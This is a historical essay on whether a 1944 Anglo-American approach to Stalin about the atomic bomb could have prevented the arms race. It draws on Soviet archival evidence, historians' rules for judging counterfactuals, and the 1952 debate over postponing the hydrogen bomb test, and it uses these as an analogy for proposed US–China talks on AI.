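In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. It had hardly looked for deposits at home, and the one Czechoslovak mine it knew of would not yield much. A Soviet mission to defeated Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. The first plutonium production reactor then broke down and stood idle for a year, and Soviet plants produced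 no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. The test that surprised Washington came two years later than that, in 1949, and better stolen drawings would have done little to reduce the delays in producing plutonium.

The espionage objection is therefore weaker than its supporters sometimes assume. Copying the American bomb saved the Soviets from having to choose and test a design of their own, but they still had to find the ore, build the reactors and learn to run them. Stalin's August 1945 order launching the crash programme told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work to get "more complete technical and economic information" about the uranium industry and atomic bombs, so he evidently did not think his spies had already obtained everything. The United States still had knowledge that Moscow wanted, and a leader could have included it in an offer. But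 reactor and uranium technology was also what the Soviets most needed for a bomb, so sharing it would have been a major concession.

Spying also helped create the Soviet programme. Before the war, the Kremlin had assumed that nobody could develop an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that secret reports from Britain and the United States overturned that assumption and led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own nuclear physicists.

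### A small project until August 1945

Stalin's first decision committed him to little. On 28 September 1942 he signed the State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942), which ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume the uranium research that the invasion had interrupted. The academy had to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible, set up a special laboratory, and separate enough uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, for physical research. According to Holloway, Stalin acted because of information about German work on a bomb, which had reached him by a route other than the London agents whom Beria distrusted. A catalogue of Russia's Presidential Library lists a note on the military use of uranium that Beria sent to Stalin about a week later, whose subject includes whether such work was worth doing at all.

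Work on the order went badly during the Battle of Stalingrad. In February 1943 the secretariat of the Council of People's Commissars (1943) sent Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister then responsible, a list of what the scientists had achieved. The laboratory had been set up in Kazan under Kurchatov. One of the two machines for separating uranium was still only a design, and the plans for the other had reached the factory two months late. The research needed for the April report could not begin until both machines worked. The ministries had not supplied the materials and two lathes that the project needed, because the academy had not submitted the request forms.

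Even Kurchatov, who had been protecting ships against mines, at first doubted that scientists should work in wartime on a bomb that could not be ready in time. By 1944 he had changed his mind and was pressing the government to do more. He wrote to Beria on 29 September 1944 that foreign countries had concentrated scientific and engineering power on the problem at an unprecedented scale, while the position at home remained "completely unsatisfactory". Ten or eleven days earlier, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill had ruled out the approach to Moscow that Bohr wanted. If they had approved it, their message would have reached a government whose own chief scientist could not get it to take the bomb seriously.

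The project grew faster after Beria took it over from Molotov at the end of 1944, but it stayed small. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people in early 1945, or perhaps fewer. Much of the work still took place in laboratories. In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory.

The 1942 order had called for research into whether a bomb was possible. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the State Defense Committee (1945) ordered the development and production of one, again over Stalin's signature. It set up a Special Committee of nine under Beria, with Kurchatov and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa as its scientists. It also created a directorate to run the research institutes and factories, led by the man who had until then run the munitions ministry. The Special Committee could exploit uranium deposits in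 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. No other organisation could interfere in the directorate's work, or even ask about it, without special permission.

Stalin pushed the project further on 25 January 1946, when he met Kurchatov at the Kremlin for an hour. According to Kurchatov's notes, Stalin told him not to waste time on small-scale work or look for the cheapest methods, but to proceed "on a Russian scale". He also wanted to reward scientists with cars and country houses. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and left the European part of the country in ruins. By 1951, according to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the atomic project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

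These documents show that Stalin was not racing for the bomb in 1944, which refutes the version of the second objection that has him racing since 1942. But they do not show that he was indifferent to having one. The wartime project was small because the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival, Beria distrusted his agents and nobody had yet shown that a bomb would work. None of these is a reason to expect that Stalin would have agreed to do without a bomb once he knew that the Americans had one.

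### Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima

Truman recalled that Stalin gave a hopeful reply to his news at Potsdam, but other witnesses remembered it differently. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, who stood nearby, remembered Stalin only thanking Truman, while Stalin's interpreter said that he nodded without speaking. Three Soviet officials who were there, Molotov, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and Andrei Gromyko, wrote that Stalin afterwards talked about having to speed up the Soviet project, or about the Americans using the bomb to shape the peace. If their memories are right, Truman's news had begun to change Stalin's mind before the bombing of Hiroshima. But they wrote long afterwards, and no order matching their accounts came until 20 August.

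Holloway thinks Hiroshima still came as a shock. The bomb was more destructive than the Soviets had expected. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised Stalin territory and rights in return for entering the war against Japan. He was about to do so, and he brought the attack forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he joined it.

In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway explained that Soviet leaders, including Stalin, thought Japan was already beaten. They saw the bombing as a move against them, meant to cheat them of their gains in the Far East and make them more obliging about Europe. Stalin decided to be less obliging, because he expected one concession to bring demands for more. He rebuked Molotov for seeming too soft with the West and demanded a firm policy.

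Stalin saw the United States demobilising and expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years, so he was not acting out of panic about an American attack. He knew from Fuchs's reports how few bombs the Americans had (nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947). He wanted to build his own bomb quickly and, until he had it, to keep the Americans from benefiting politically from theirs.

This is the best evidence for the third premise of the early-engagement argument, that building and using the weapon closed the opening. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had made a laboratory project the state's first priority and staked his prestige on not being intimidated. Craig and Radchenko also find that his policy hardened, according to a 2009 Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. The evidence does not establish that there had been much of an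 opening to close. Before August, Stalin may have been indifferent to a weapon he did not yet believe in, which would have been a poor basis for an agreement to control it.

### Inspection

Any agreement on atomic energy would have needed a way to check for cheating. The Soviet record on this is more varied than the flat refusal Americans remembered, but it supports much the same conclusion.

Craig and Radchenko found that in late 1945 Stalin listened to Maxim Litvinov, one of his more moderate diplomats, and made concessions on international control. They interpret these concessions as a "semblance of cooperation", because under United Nations control Stalin could veto anything he disliked in the Security Council. The timing fits their reading, since the Soviets accepted the American proposal for an atomic energy commission in December 1945, a month before the Kremlin meeting at which Stalin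 promised Kurchatov unlimited help.

Cables between Stalin and Molotov show how the Soviet position on inspection changed in the autumn of 1946. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation at the United Nations, complained to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He argued that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Ten days later, as American delegates attacked the Soviet disarmament proposals for omitting international control, Molotov suggested adding a provision for permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it.

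This was a large concession on paper, but Molotov placed the inspectors within the Security Council system, where the same veto applied, and he was answering criticism in a public debate. In his introduction to the cables for the Wilson Center, Holloway warns against taking the two men's careful attention to the negotiations as a sign that they thought agreement possible or even desirable. According to Bischof's summary, Craig and Radchenko similarly argue that the Soviets would have liked to obtain American secrets through a control scheme but did not want inspectors, then or later in the Cold War. By November 1948 Moscow was telling its delegates that quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

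Four decades later Gromyko, who had answered Baruch at the United Nations in June 1946, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. This is one diplomat's recollection, though people quote it as the last word on Stalin's intentions, and Holloway had earlier cautioned readers about Gromyko's memoirs. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. He described two governments that each expected the other to keep the bomb, and did not claim that Stalin would have refused whatever the Americans did.

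The objection about inspection is harder for advocates of early talks to answer than the one about Stalin's pride. Hiroshima made Stalin more stubborn, so he might have been less stubborn before it. But Soviet secrecy was much older than the bomb, and a government that ran labour camps and feared foreign observers would have been no more willing to admit inspectors in 1944 than in 1946. Craig and Radchenko argue that neither country could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other was cheating, and earlier talks would not have made cheating easier to detect.

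### What an earlier approach would have met

A private message to Stalin in 1944 would have revealed little that his agents had not already sent. But the Soviet leadership, including Beria, doubted the agents' reports, and Kurchatov could not get the resources he wanted. A statement from the president of the United States that the weapon was real and nearly ready could have settled those doubts at once, and Kurchatov might then have got his crash programme a year early. Even an approach that disclosed no technical secrets could therefore have shortened the American lead, as Stimson later feared his own proposal might.

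It is uncertain how much difference this would have made. The Soviet Union had no uranium supply in 1944 and was still fighting Germany, so Stalin could not have moved 600,000 people into atomic work, no matter how convinced he was. But prospecting and reactor design could have started sooner.

Silence may also have done damage. Stalin knew that his allies were building the bomb and not telling him. Holloway thinks that telling him might have lessened some of the bomb's "poisonous legacy" for relations between the two countries. This is a historian's judgement about Stalin's psychology, and Holloway cites no document in which Stalin complains of the silence. He also thinks that telling Stalin could have backfired. Stalin might have asked for details, and if the Americans had refused, he would probably have heard the message as a threat from people who had something he lacked. The silence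 of 1944 cannot explain the spying, which had begun three years earlier.

Holloway began *Stalin and the Bomb* sharing Bohr's view but had lost that faith by the time he finished it. He finds it very hard to believe that Stalin would have seen the bomb as a common danger and a basis for cooperation, and he notes that Truman did not see it that way either. He still thinks Truman should have followed his advisers' recommendation and spoken plainly to Stalin at Potsdam. Between Hiroshima and the opening of the United Nations talks in June 1946, the two governments discussed the bomb with each other only to arrange for a commission to meet.

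Holloway concludes that advance notice probably would not have brought Stalin to accept international control. In his account, the American monopoly alarmed Stalin more than the bomb itself, and the obvious way to end the monopoly was to build a Soviet bomb. If that is right, the content of an offer mattered more than its date. Bohr's exploratory conversation would have left the monopoly in place. Stimson's proposal to halt American bomb-making did address Stalin's worry, but it came after Hiroshima and would have left the existing American bombs intact. Nobody in Washington was proposing such terms in 1944, when the Soviet project was small enough for Stalin to give up in a deal without losing much.

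The strongest archival support for acting early comes from how spying affected American politics. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, defected in September 1945 with evidence of an atomic spy ring, and the story became public in early 1946. Craig and Radchenko argue that from then on it would have been political suicide for Truman to seriously propose sharing anything with Moscow. They suspect that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, leaked the story to stop any scheme for international control. Roosevelt had known about Soviet spying since 1943, but voters had not, so he could have approached Stalin without having to defend himself against a public scandal. That opportunity ended when the story broke. But Craig and Radchenko think that even without the scandal, Stalin would have rejected any scheme that meant surrendering the weapons to an international authority,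 whatever tactics Washington used.

The evidence is uneven, and Holloway found much richer sources on Soviet scientists than on foreign policy. Stalin and Beria kept atomic decisions to themselves and allowed very little discussion of them, even inside the government. When Holloway published his book, foreign researchers could not use the Presidential Archive, which held many of the most important papers, and had to rely on documents that officials chose to release. He warned that single documents taken out of their files can mislead. More documents have come out since, but decrees record orders without the reasons for them, and Kurchatov's notes of January 1946 describe a decision that Stalin had already made.

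Nobody offered Stalin a bargain over the bomb during the war, so there is no Soviet reply to study. Researchers have also found no wartime Soviet paper in the archives that weighs such a bargain. Stalin may still have considered one without writing his thoughts down. A similar gap in American or British records would be stronger evidence that nobody had considered the idea, because officials in Washington and London argued such questions in memoranda.

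## How historians test claims of a missed opportunity

The claim that an agreement was lost in 1944 depends on how Stalin would have answered a proposal. Historians often make counterfactual claims like this, and since the 1990s some historians and political scientists have tried to specify what evidence such claims require.

Historians can prove a missed opening for talks fairly easily, and American and British papers are enough to prove the one in 1944. A missed opportunity for agreement is harder to prove. Historians must show that the decision-makers could have chosen otherwise, that the other side would probably have responded, and that the resulting agreement could have lasted. One side's archives can settle the first point but provide little evidence on the other two.

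In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson (1997) defines a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties "preferred or would have preferred to nonagreement". In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, published the same year, she argues that Soviet and American leaders often had complementary goals but failed to reach attainable agreements because neither trusted the other. Her five cases begin after Stalin's death in 1953, so she does not apply this test to the atomic case of 1944–45.

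The words "would have preferred" let the standard apply to a government that had no view of a bargain because nobody had offered it one, which may describe Stalin's in 1944. They also make the standard easier to abuse, since archives hold no record of a preference that nobody formed.

### Rules for judging a what-if

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin drew up the best-known rules in 1996, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. They divide a counterfactual into an antecedent, which is the change one imagines, and a consequent, which is what supposedly follows. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, restates their six criteria and amends them. In plain words, they are:

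1. State exactly what changes and what follows from it.
2. Make sure that the assumptions joining the two are compatible with each other. The technical word for this is *cotenability*.
3. Change as little of the real past as possible (the *minimal-rewrite* rule).
4. Rely on theories that already have good support.
5. Stay consistent with known statistical patterns.
6. Use generalisations that also predict something observable in other cases, so that someone can check them. Tetlock and Belkin call this *projectability*.

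The second rule is easy to break without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that canals and cars, invented earlier than they really were, would have replaced railways. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

Levy treats the fifth and sixth rules as part of the fourth, because a theory must meet both to count as well established. He adds that predictions should be short-range, since each further link in the causal chain is another point at which other events could change the outcome. Analysts should also look for later developments that would have returned history to its original course, and compare their favoured account with rival ones.

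Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, finds many of the proposed criteria unrealistically strict and argues that ordinary history also depends on inference, because leaders seldom leave reliable evidence of their motives. His best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Officials from the Kennedy administration long maintained that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer beforehand. They had no evidence for this, but it became conventional wisdom and influenced later policy, including in Vietnam. Soviet evidence that emerged under Gorbachev indicated instead that Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships.

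How a question is framed also affects the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. Logically the two questions have the same answer, but the experts saw considerably more room for chance when they considered the violent alternatives. Similarly, someone who asks what Roosevelt missed is likely to see more chance of a different outcome in 1944 than someone who asks why an arms race happened, even if both have read the same papers.

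### Two disputes that new archives changed

In the spring and summer of 1949, as the Communists were winning the Chinese civil war, the American ambassador, John Leighton Stuart, stayed in Nanjing and talked to Huang Hua, a Communist official who had studied at the university Stuart ran. At the end of June, Huang told him that Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai would welcome a visit to Beijing. Washington ordered Stuart not to go. Several historians, working mostly from American documents, later argued that the United States had missed a chance to have tolerable relations with the new China, and perhaps to avoid fighting it in Korea from late 1950.

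The American documents proved that an alternative existed, because Truman could have let Stuart travel. Chinese documents released from the 1980s onwards provided evidence of what the visit might have achieved. In a 1997 article, the historian Chen Jian used them to argue that the lost chance was a myth. Mao had approved Huang's contacts with Stuart, but he was in no hurry for American recognition, wanted Washington to break with the Nationalists first and found hostility to the United States useful for keeping the revolution going at home. Mao also announced on 30 June that China would "lean to one side", the Soviet side, when his deputy Liu Shaoqi was already in Moscow for secret talks. Washington refused the visit on 1 July, so the refusal cannot have caused either decision.

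This narrowed the claim but did not end the argument. The political scientist Thomas Christensen asked what the missed chance could have achieved. He agreed that friendship was out of reach in 1949, but thought that American recognition and a hands-off policy towards Taiwan might have limited the fighting in Korea a year later. An American embassy in Beijing would at least have given China a direct way to deliver its warnings against an advance towards its border. Christensen's version is easier to support with evidence because it depends on Mao having been cautious about war rather than friendly.

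The second dispute is about a note of 10 March 1952, in which Stalin proposed to the United States, Britain and France a peace treaty with a united Germany. The country could have its own army but could not join any alliance directed against its wartime enemies. West Germany was about to join a Western European army, and its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, saw the note as an attempt to prevent that. The Western governments replied on 25 March that free elections had to come first and that a united Germany must be able to choose its own partners. They never held a conference to find out whether Stalin meant his offer. In the 1980s the historian Rolf Steininger, using Western archives, argued that they should have.

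Soviet and East German papers became available after 1990. Gerhard Wettig concluded from Soviet Foreign Ministry files that officials had designed Stalin's 1952 note to turn West Germans against rearmament and had not prepared for a real negotiation. Wilfried Loth, who relied partly on notes kept by the East German president, Wilhelm Pieck, continued to believe that Stalin wanted a united, neutral Germany. Most historians side with Wettig. A record of Stalin's meeting with the East German leaders on 7 April 1952 does not settle the question. He told them that the West would reject any proposal and that they should organise their own state, but the West had already replied to the note by then, so his remarks are consistent with either an insincere offer or a sincere one that had just been rejected.

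The best evidence in the Chinese case dates from before the American refusal, so it gives some indication of what Mao wanted before Washington disappointed him. The remark of April 1952 came too late for that. Most of the evidence about Stalin and atomic control is also too late, because his order for a crash programme, his delegates' conduct at the United Nations and Gromyko's recollection all concern the Soviet position after Hiroshima.

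In both disputes, the newer documents made a grand settlement look less likely than its advocates had supposed, but they did much less to weaken the case for finding out whether one was possible. Western governments could have attended a conference in 1952 without believing the note, though they feared that even a sham negotiation would delay the treaties with Adenauer.

### Roosevelt approaches Stalin in autumn 1944

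*Clarity.* Suppose that in October 1944 Roosevelt sends a trusted envoy to tell Stalin privately that the Americans and British are working on an atomic weapon, and to ask how the Soviet Union would regard controlling it after the war. The envoy gives no technical details. This is close to what Bohr later said he had in mind. The message could have been delivered, since Churchill was in Moscow that month for talks with Stalin, and the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, attended some of them. Three different outcomes might follow: Stalin agrees to talk further, the two countries agree on a system of control, or the arms race never happens. People who call 1944 a missed opportunity often move from the first claim to the third without defending the step.

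Levy reports several ways of deciding whether an untaken option was a real one. The historian Niall Ferguson would admit only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Approaching the Soviets about the bomb passes this test, because Bohr proposed it in a memorandum and Roosevelt and Churchill recorded their rejection of it. The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen also require the option to have been "narrowly defeated". It probably fails that test, because the Hyde Park agreement shows no sign of a close decision.

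Levy's own test depends on why leaders passed over the option. It is easy to imagine a different choice if the cause was an accident or an unpredictable leader's whim, but not if leaders judged that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. Roosevelt's reasons are too uncertain to settle the matter. Bush and Conant gave Stimson similar advice that September, but it never reached the president. This seems to have been more than an accident, because according to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules silenced both men, and Szilard too, in late 1944 and early 1945. Giving their views a proper hearing would have required changing how the Manhattan Project worked.

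Changing the leader would be a smaller alteration. Levy considers deaths in office good material for counterfactuals because they replace one person and leave the institutions alone. If Roosevelt had died seven months earlier, Henry Wallace would have become president. In 1946 Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, complained that the Baruch Plan asked Moscow to show its only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, before Washington decided whether to continue the game. As president, he might well have approached Moscow, but that doesn't show that Roosevelt came close to doing so.

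Most versions of the story have difficulty with cotenability, the requirement that a counterfactual's assumptions be compatible with one another. Roosevelt could not approach Stalin without either getting Churchill's consent or breaking their agreement, so one must assume either that Churchill would have consented or that Roosevelt would have risked angering an ally who had scientists at Los Alamos and a share in the uranium arrangements. The assumptions about Stalin are harder still to reconcile. An approach would have been timely because he had not yet committed himself to the bomb, but that was partly because he and Beria were unsure it would work. To bargain over the weapon, he would have had to take it seriously, and Roosevelt's message would itself have helped to convince him. He would also have had to respond with interest in control before expanding his own programme, and nothing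 in the Soviet papers suggests that order.

The common argument that disclosure would have been harmless because Stalin already knew about the bomb project also needs care. If he did know, only the gesture of telling him could have impressed him. That gesture may have been valuable, but historians can't also count the information as a gift.

*Theory and statistics.* The best-supported generalisation suggests that a durable agreement was unlikely. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare, which is that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side tends to expose the other to attack. This was as true in 1944 as in 1946. There is no comparably well-supported generalisation about how a dictator reacts to early candour from an ally. Larson's research on mistrust suggests that a good reaction is possible, but it does not establish how common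 one is. There are too few similar approaches to support any statistic.

*Projectability.* If Bohr was right that an offer looks less coercive before a weapon exists, rivals should respond better to early offers than to late ones in other fields too. The hydrogen bomb and a few other weapons allow a rough check.

Forecasts of what would have happened become less reliable the further they reach in time. The forecast that Stalin would have sent some kind of encouraging answer before the Yalta conference of February 1945 covers about four months, while the forecast that the Cold War arms race would not have happened covers decades. Levy points out that the probability of a long chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its links. A chain in which Stalin replies seriously, the two governments agree on terms, both carry them out and the arrangement survives its first crisis has four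 links. Even if each had a 70 per cent chance once the one before had happened, which is generous, the whole chain would have a chance of only about 24 per cent.

*Events that restore the old course.* Levy illustrates this test with a remark about Vietnam. A Vietcong attack at Pleiku in 1965 is often said to have caused American escalation, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy, who later wrote one of the main critical accounts of Roosevelt's silence about the bomb, observed that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would have come along soon. Several events in 1945 could likewise have restored the old course. Roosevelt died in April and left the matter to a vice-president who knew nothing about it, the allies fell out over Poland, and a single defection could set off a Soviet spy scandal. Most importantly, even if Roosevelt had told Stalin about the bomb, the United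 States would probably still have bombed Hiroshima. Stalin would have had more warning, but he would have seen the same demonstration of American power on the eve of his own attack on Japan.

*Rival stories.* At least one other sequence fits the evidence as well as the hopeful one. In it, Roosevelt approaches Stalin, who welcomes scientific exchange, learns what he can and continues his own bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on Craig and Radchenko, say Stalin saw exchange as a way to extract knowledge from the Americans. Holloway describes a worse version, in which Stalin asks for details, Roosevelt refuses, and the two fall out over the bomb a year early.

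The counterfactual is fairly plausible as a claim that further talks might have followed, but weak as an account of how the arms race could have been avoided. To avoid the race, Stalin would have had to believe in the bomb without rushing to build one, and then many years would have had to pass with very little going wrong.

### What historians conclude about the atomic opening

Bundy gave the most quoted verdict in *Danger and Survival* (1988). According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he judged Roosevelt the "largest single cause" of the lack of serious communication with Russia before Hiroshima, with Churchill's opposition second. In Bundy's account, Roosevelt kept everything to himself and never decided more than the moment required. Secrecy made this worse, because officials confused protecting technical secrets with deciding whether to seek an agreement. Bundy was explaining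 why the two sides did not talk seriously, and he does not claim in this verdict that talks would have produced a treaty.

His method was to reconstruct a decision and then ask how it could have gone differently. *Thermonuclear Thucydides*, an admiring Los Angeles Times review from December 1988, objected that he imagined presidents deciding with a few advisers and treated Congress and public opinion as manageable. The objection is weaker for 1944, when hardly anyone in Congress knew about the bomb, but it applies strongly to any agreement that came out of the approach, since the Senate would have had to approve a treaty and voters would have learned what their president had offered.

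The historian Martin Sherwin went further than Bundy and saw a policy behind the silence. In *A World Destroyed* (1975) he argued that Roosevelt had sided with Churchill in keeping the bomb as an Anglo-American diplomatic asset for the postwar years, and had passed this policy on to Truman. If so, the opening was real, because Roosevelt heard an alternative and declined it, but it was harder to use than if he had merely put off the question. Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) spread the responsibility more evenly, arguing that in 1945 and 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was ready to take the risks the other required for an agreement. Both men published long before the Soviet archives opened and knew the American side far better.

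None of the three shows that agreement was likely, so they conflict with Zaidi and Dafoe less than they seem to. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control *overdetermined*, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, but they are referring to the negotiations that began after Hiroshima. Some of those causes were weaker or absent in autumn 1944.

| Obstacle | In 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe | In autumn 1944 |
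|---|---|---|
| Order of concessions | Soviet resources surveyed first, American bombs surrendered last | No finished bombs to surrender, but a large American lead |
| Inspection | Enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal threat to Moscow | Much the same |
| American support | Many officials wanted the bomb for deterrence and leverage | Very few officials knew; Roosevelt and Churchill meant to keep it secret |
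| Stalin's own programme | Fully committed | A small research project |
| Relations | Disputes over Germany, Poland, Romania and Iran, and a spy scandal | Wartime allies, with trouble over Poland already growing |

If failure was *overdetermined*, this comparison is less encouraging, because the problem of inspection could have been enough to prevent control even with the other obstacles smaller in 1944. An advocate of the missed opportunity has to show that inspection alone would not have prevented an agreement, or find an agreement that needed little inspection. Bundy mentioned a more modest bargain, in which the Soviet Union could have built bombs while both sides limited their numbers and uses. According to the review of his book, nobody seriously considered this after the Baruch Plan failed. It would have removed the objection that Stalin would never give up his own weapon. Limits on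 numbers would still have needed inspection, though a promise about use would have needed much less.

Zaidi and Dafoe reach their conclusion by asking what would have had to be different for control to succeed, and they find only "distant" possibilities. Levy considers this method legitimate, and it is a useful check on stories that begin with one small change. But some of the changes are less remote than others. Zaidi and Dafoe take one from the historian Vladislav Zubok: the Soviet Union might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. He was 66 and in poor health. By Levy's standard, the death of an ageing leader is among the smallest changes one can make, although nobody can say with confidence what his successors would have done.

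Hindsight is another reason for caution. Levy notes that people who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely, and sometimes describe an event as overdetermined even though contemporaries thought it improbable. His example is the end of the Cold War. Hindsight is less of a concern with the failure of atomic control, since many people in 1946 expected it.

Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about relying on a single case fits awkwardly with their claim that the failure was overdetermined. If one large shock to the decision-making could have produced a different result, as they say, the failure was somewhat less certain than "overdetermined" suggests. The two statements are compatible only if the shock had to be very large. Historians also cannot compare 1944 with a version in which somebody approached Stalin, so they cannot tell from the outcome how much the silence contributed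 to it.

With only one case, writers can also find the lesson they prefer. Hatz found that AI governance researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a cautionary tale, yet Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived the idea of international control from the report behind it. Both readings are possible because so many features of 1946 occurred together. The best remedy is to look for other cases that resemble the imagined one, as Levy recommends wherever such cases exist.

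### Whether agreement was likely and whether asking was worth it

Most of the disagreement about 1944 comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that an approach would probably have led to agreement, and the second is that an approach was worth making. Let *p* be the chance that asking changes the outcome for the better, *B* the value of that change and *C* the expected loss from asking, including the harm done if it fails. The first claim requires *p* to be more than one half, while the second requires only that *p* × *B* be greater than *C*. If the value of avoiding the arms race was fifty times the expected loss from asking, Roosevelt should have asked as long as the chance of success was above 2 per cent.

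The historical record falls far short of supporting the first claim, and even Holloway, who was at first sympathetic to Bohr, came to doubt it. The second claim is much better supported, and it is the one that the argument for AI talks needs. Someone who wants Washington to approach Beijing before AI becomes decisive need only believe that the chance of a useful result is more than negligible and the downsides are bearable, not that China will probably sign a treaty.

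This makes the argument easier to defend but also easier to misuse, because almost any chance of averting a catastrophe seems to justify talking if the risks of talking are ignored. Those risks can be very large too, and in 1944 they might have included an earlier Soviet bomb. Other risks that Zaidi and Dafoe list, such as lost leverage, depend heavily on what the negotiators say and how publicly they say it. A private question about Stalin's attitude would have risked much less than an offer to share technical information. A proposal for AI talks likewise has to specify what Washington would disclose or give up before anyone can judge its risks.

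Historians should also judge the decision by what the decision-makers knew at the time. Roosevelt could not read Stalin's orders to his scientists and did not know that the weapon would work. This makes him less blameworthy for refusing to approach Stalin, but it does not make the refusal wise, because uncertainty about Stalin was a reason to ask him.

A claim that early engagement was a missed opportunity must also show that waiting made success less likely. Stimson could still propose an approach in September 1945, so silence in 1944 did not use up the only chance. If an approach had a 10 per cent chance of success in 1944 and a 9 per cent chance after Hiroshima, waiting did little harm, and the Americans gained by first learning whether their bomb worked. If the chance fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, waiting removed most of it. Stalin's order of August 1945 suggests that the chance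 fell, but not by how much. For AI, the case for hurrying depends on evidence that Beijing is becoming harder to bargain with as the technology improves.

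## Other talks proposed before a weapon was ready

Three Cold War cases allow a rough check of Bohr's claim that a rival will find an early offer less coercive than a late one. In 1952 advisers to the State Department proposed postponing the first test of a hydrogen bomb. Between 1968 and 1972 American officials argued over whether to ban missiles that carry several warheads. In 1972 governments signed a treaty outlawing biological weapons. The check is limited because in the first two cases Washington never sent Moscow the proposal that people later wished it had.

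### Postponing the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to develop one as fast as possible. Oppenheimer and other advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, they thought American nuclear technology was strong enough that the country could safely hold back even if the Soviet Union did not. Truman overruled them in January 1950.

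Neither government asked the other whether there was an alternative. In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy wrote that the two governments may have missed "a great opportunity for workable arms control". He could examine only the American side, so he had no better evidence of Soviet willingness than Bohr's admirers have for 1944. He also had a personal connection with the subject, as he had been secretary to a panel that tried to reopen it in 1952.

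Oppenheimer chaired the panel, which advised the State Department on disarmament. Its members included Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. By then American physicists had a promising hydrogen bomb design and planned to test it on 1 November 1952. The device weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need another 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile.

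At a meeting on 6 May, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised not to test one either. The Americans would not need to inspect Soviet territory to learn whether Moscow kept its word. Bush stressed that this was only an illustration. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, disliked it because Washington was insisting at the United Nations that disclosure and verification had to come first, and a pledge without inspection would imply that neither was necessary. Dulles suggested two other ways to gauge Soviet sincerity. Each country could open a single factory to neutral inspectors or invite the other to watch its next atomic test.

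By September the panel had turned Bush's illustration into a formal case for postponing the test and seeking a mutual ban. It argued that both countries could detect large explosions from a distance, and that a successful American test would prove a hydrogen bomb was possible and encourage the Soviets to build one. The weapon might also help the Soviets more, because the United States and its allies had more targets worth such a bomb and because it would let the Soviets get more destruction from their smaller supply of fissile material. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, answered that the Soviets would use a pause to catch up and then break it. He also thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten them into accepting disarmament.

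The test was due three days before a presidential election in which Truman was not running, and Bush thought it wrong to leave Truman's successor with such a weapon already tested. The government refused both Bush's request and a much smaller one from the physicist Hans Bethe. According to *Bethe argues against Mike test* (2012), Bethe wanted to wait only until about 15 November, and thought a delay of two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the programme.

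Some of the panel's members doubted whether they should write a report at all. On 2 September Dulles said they worried that journalists would get hold of it, according to a memorandum in the Truman Library (1952). In a memorandum printed with *Foreign Relations of the United States*' "Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons" (1952), State Department officials insisted that disarmament must not become a "political football". They also believed that the United States already held an unusually favourable position against the Soviet Union on disarmament. At a National Security Council meeting in October, the secretaries of state and defense dismissed the panel's proposal, which Truman never saw. The defense secretary, Robert Lovett, suggested destroying the papers.

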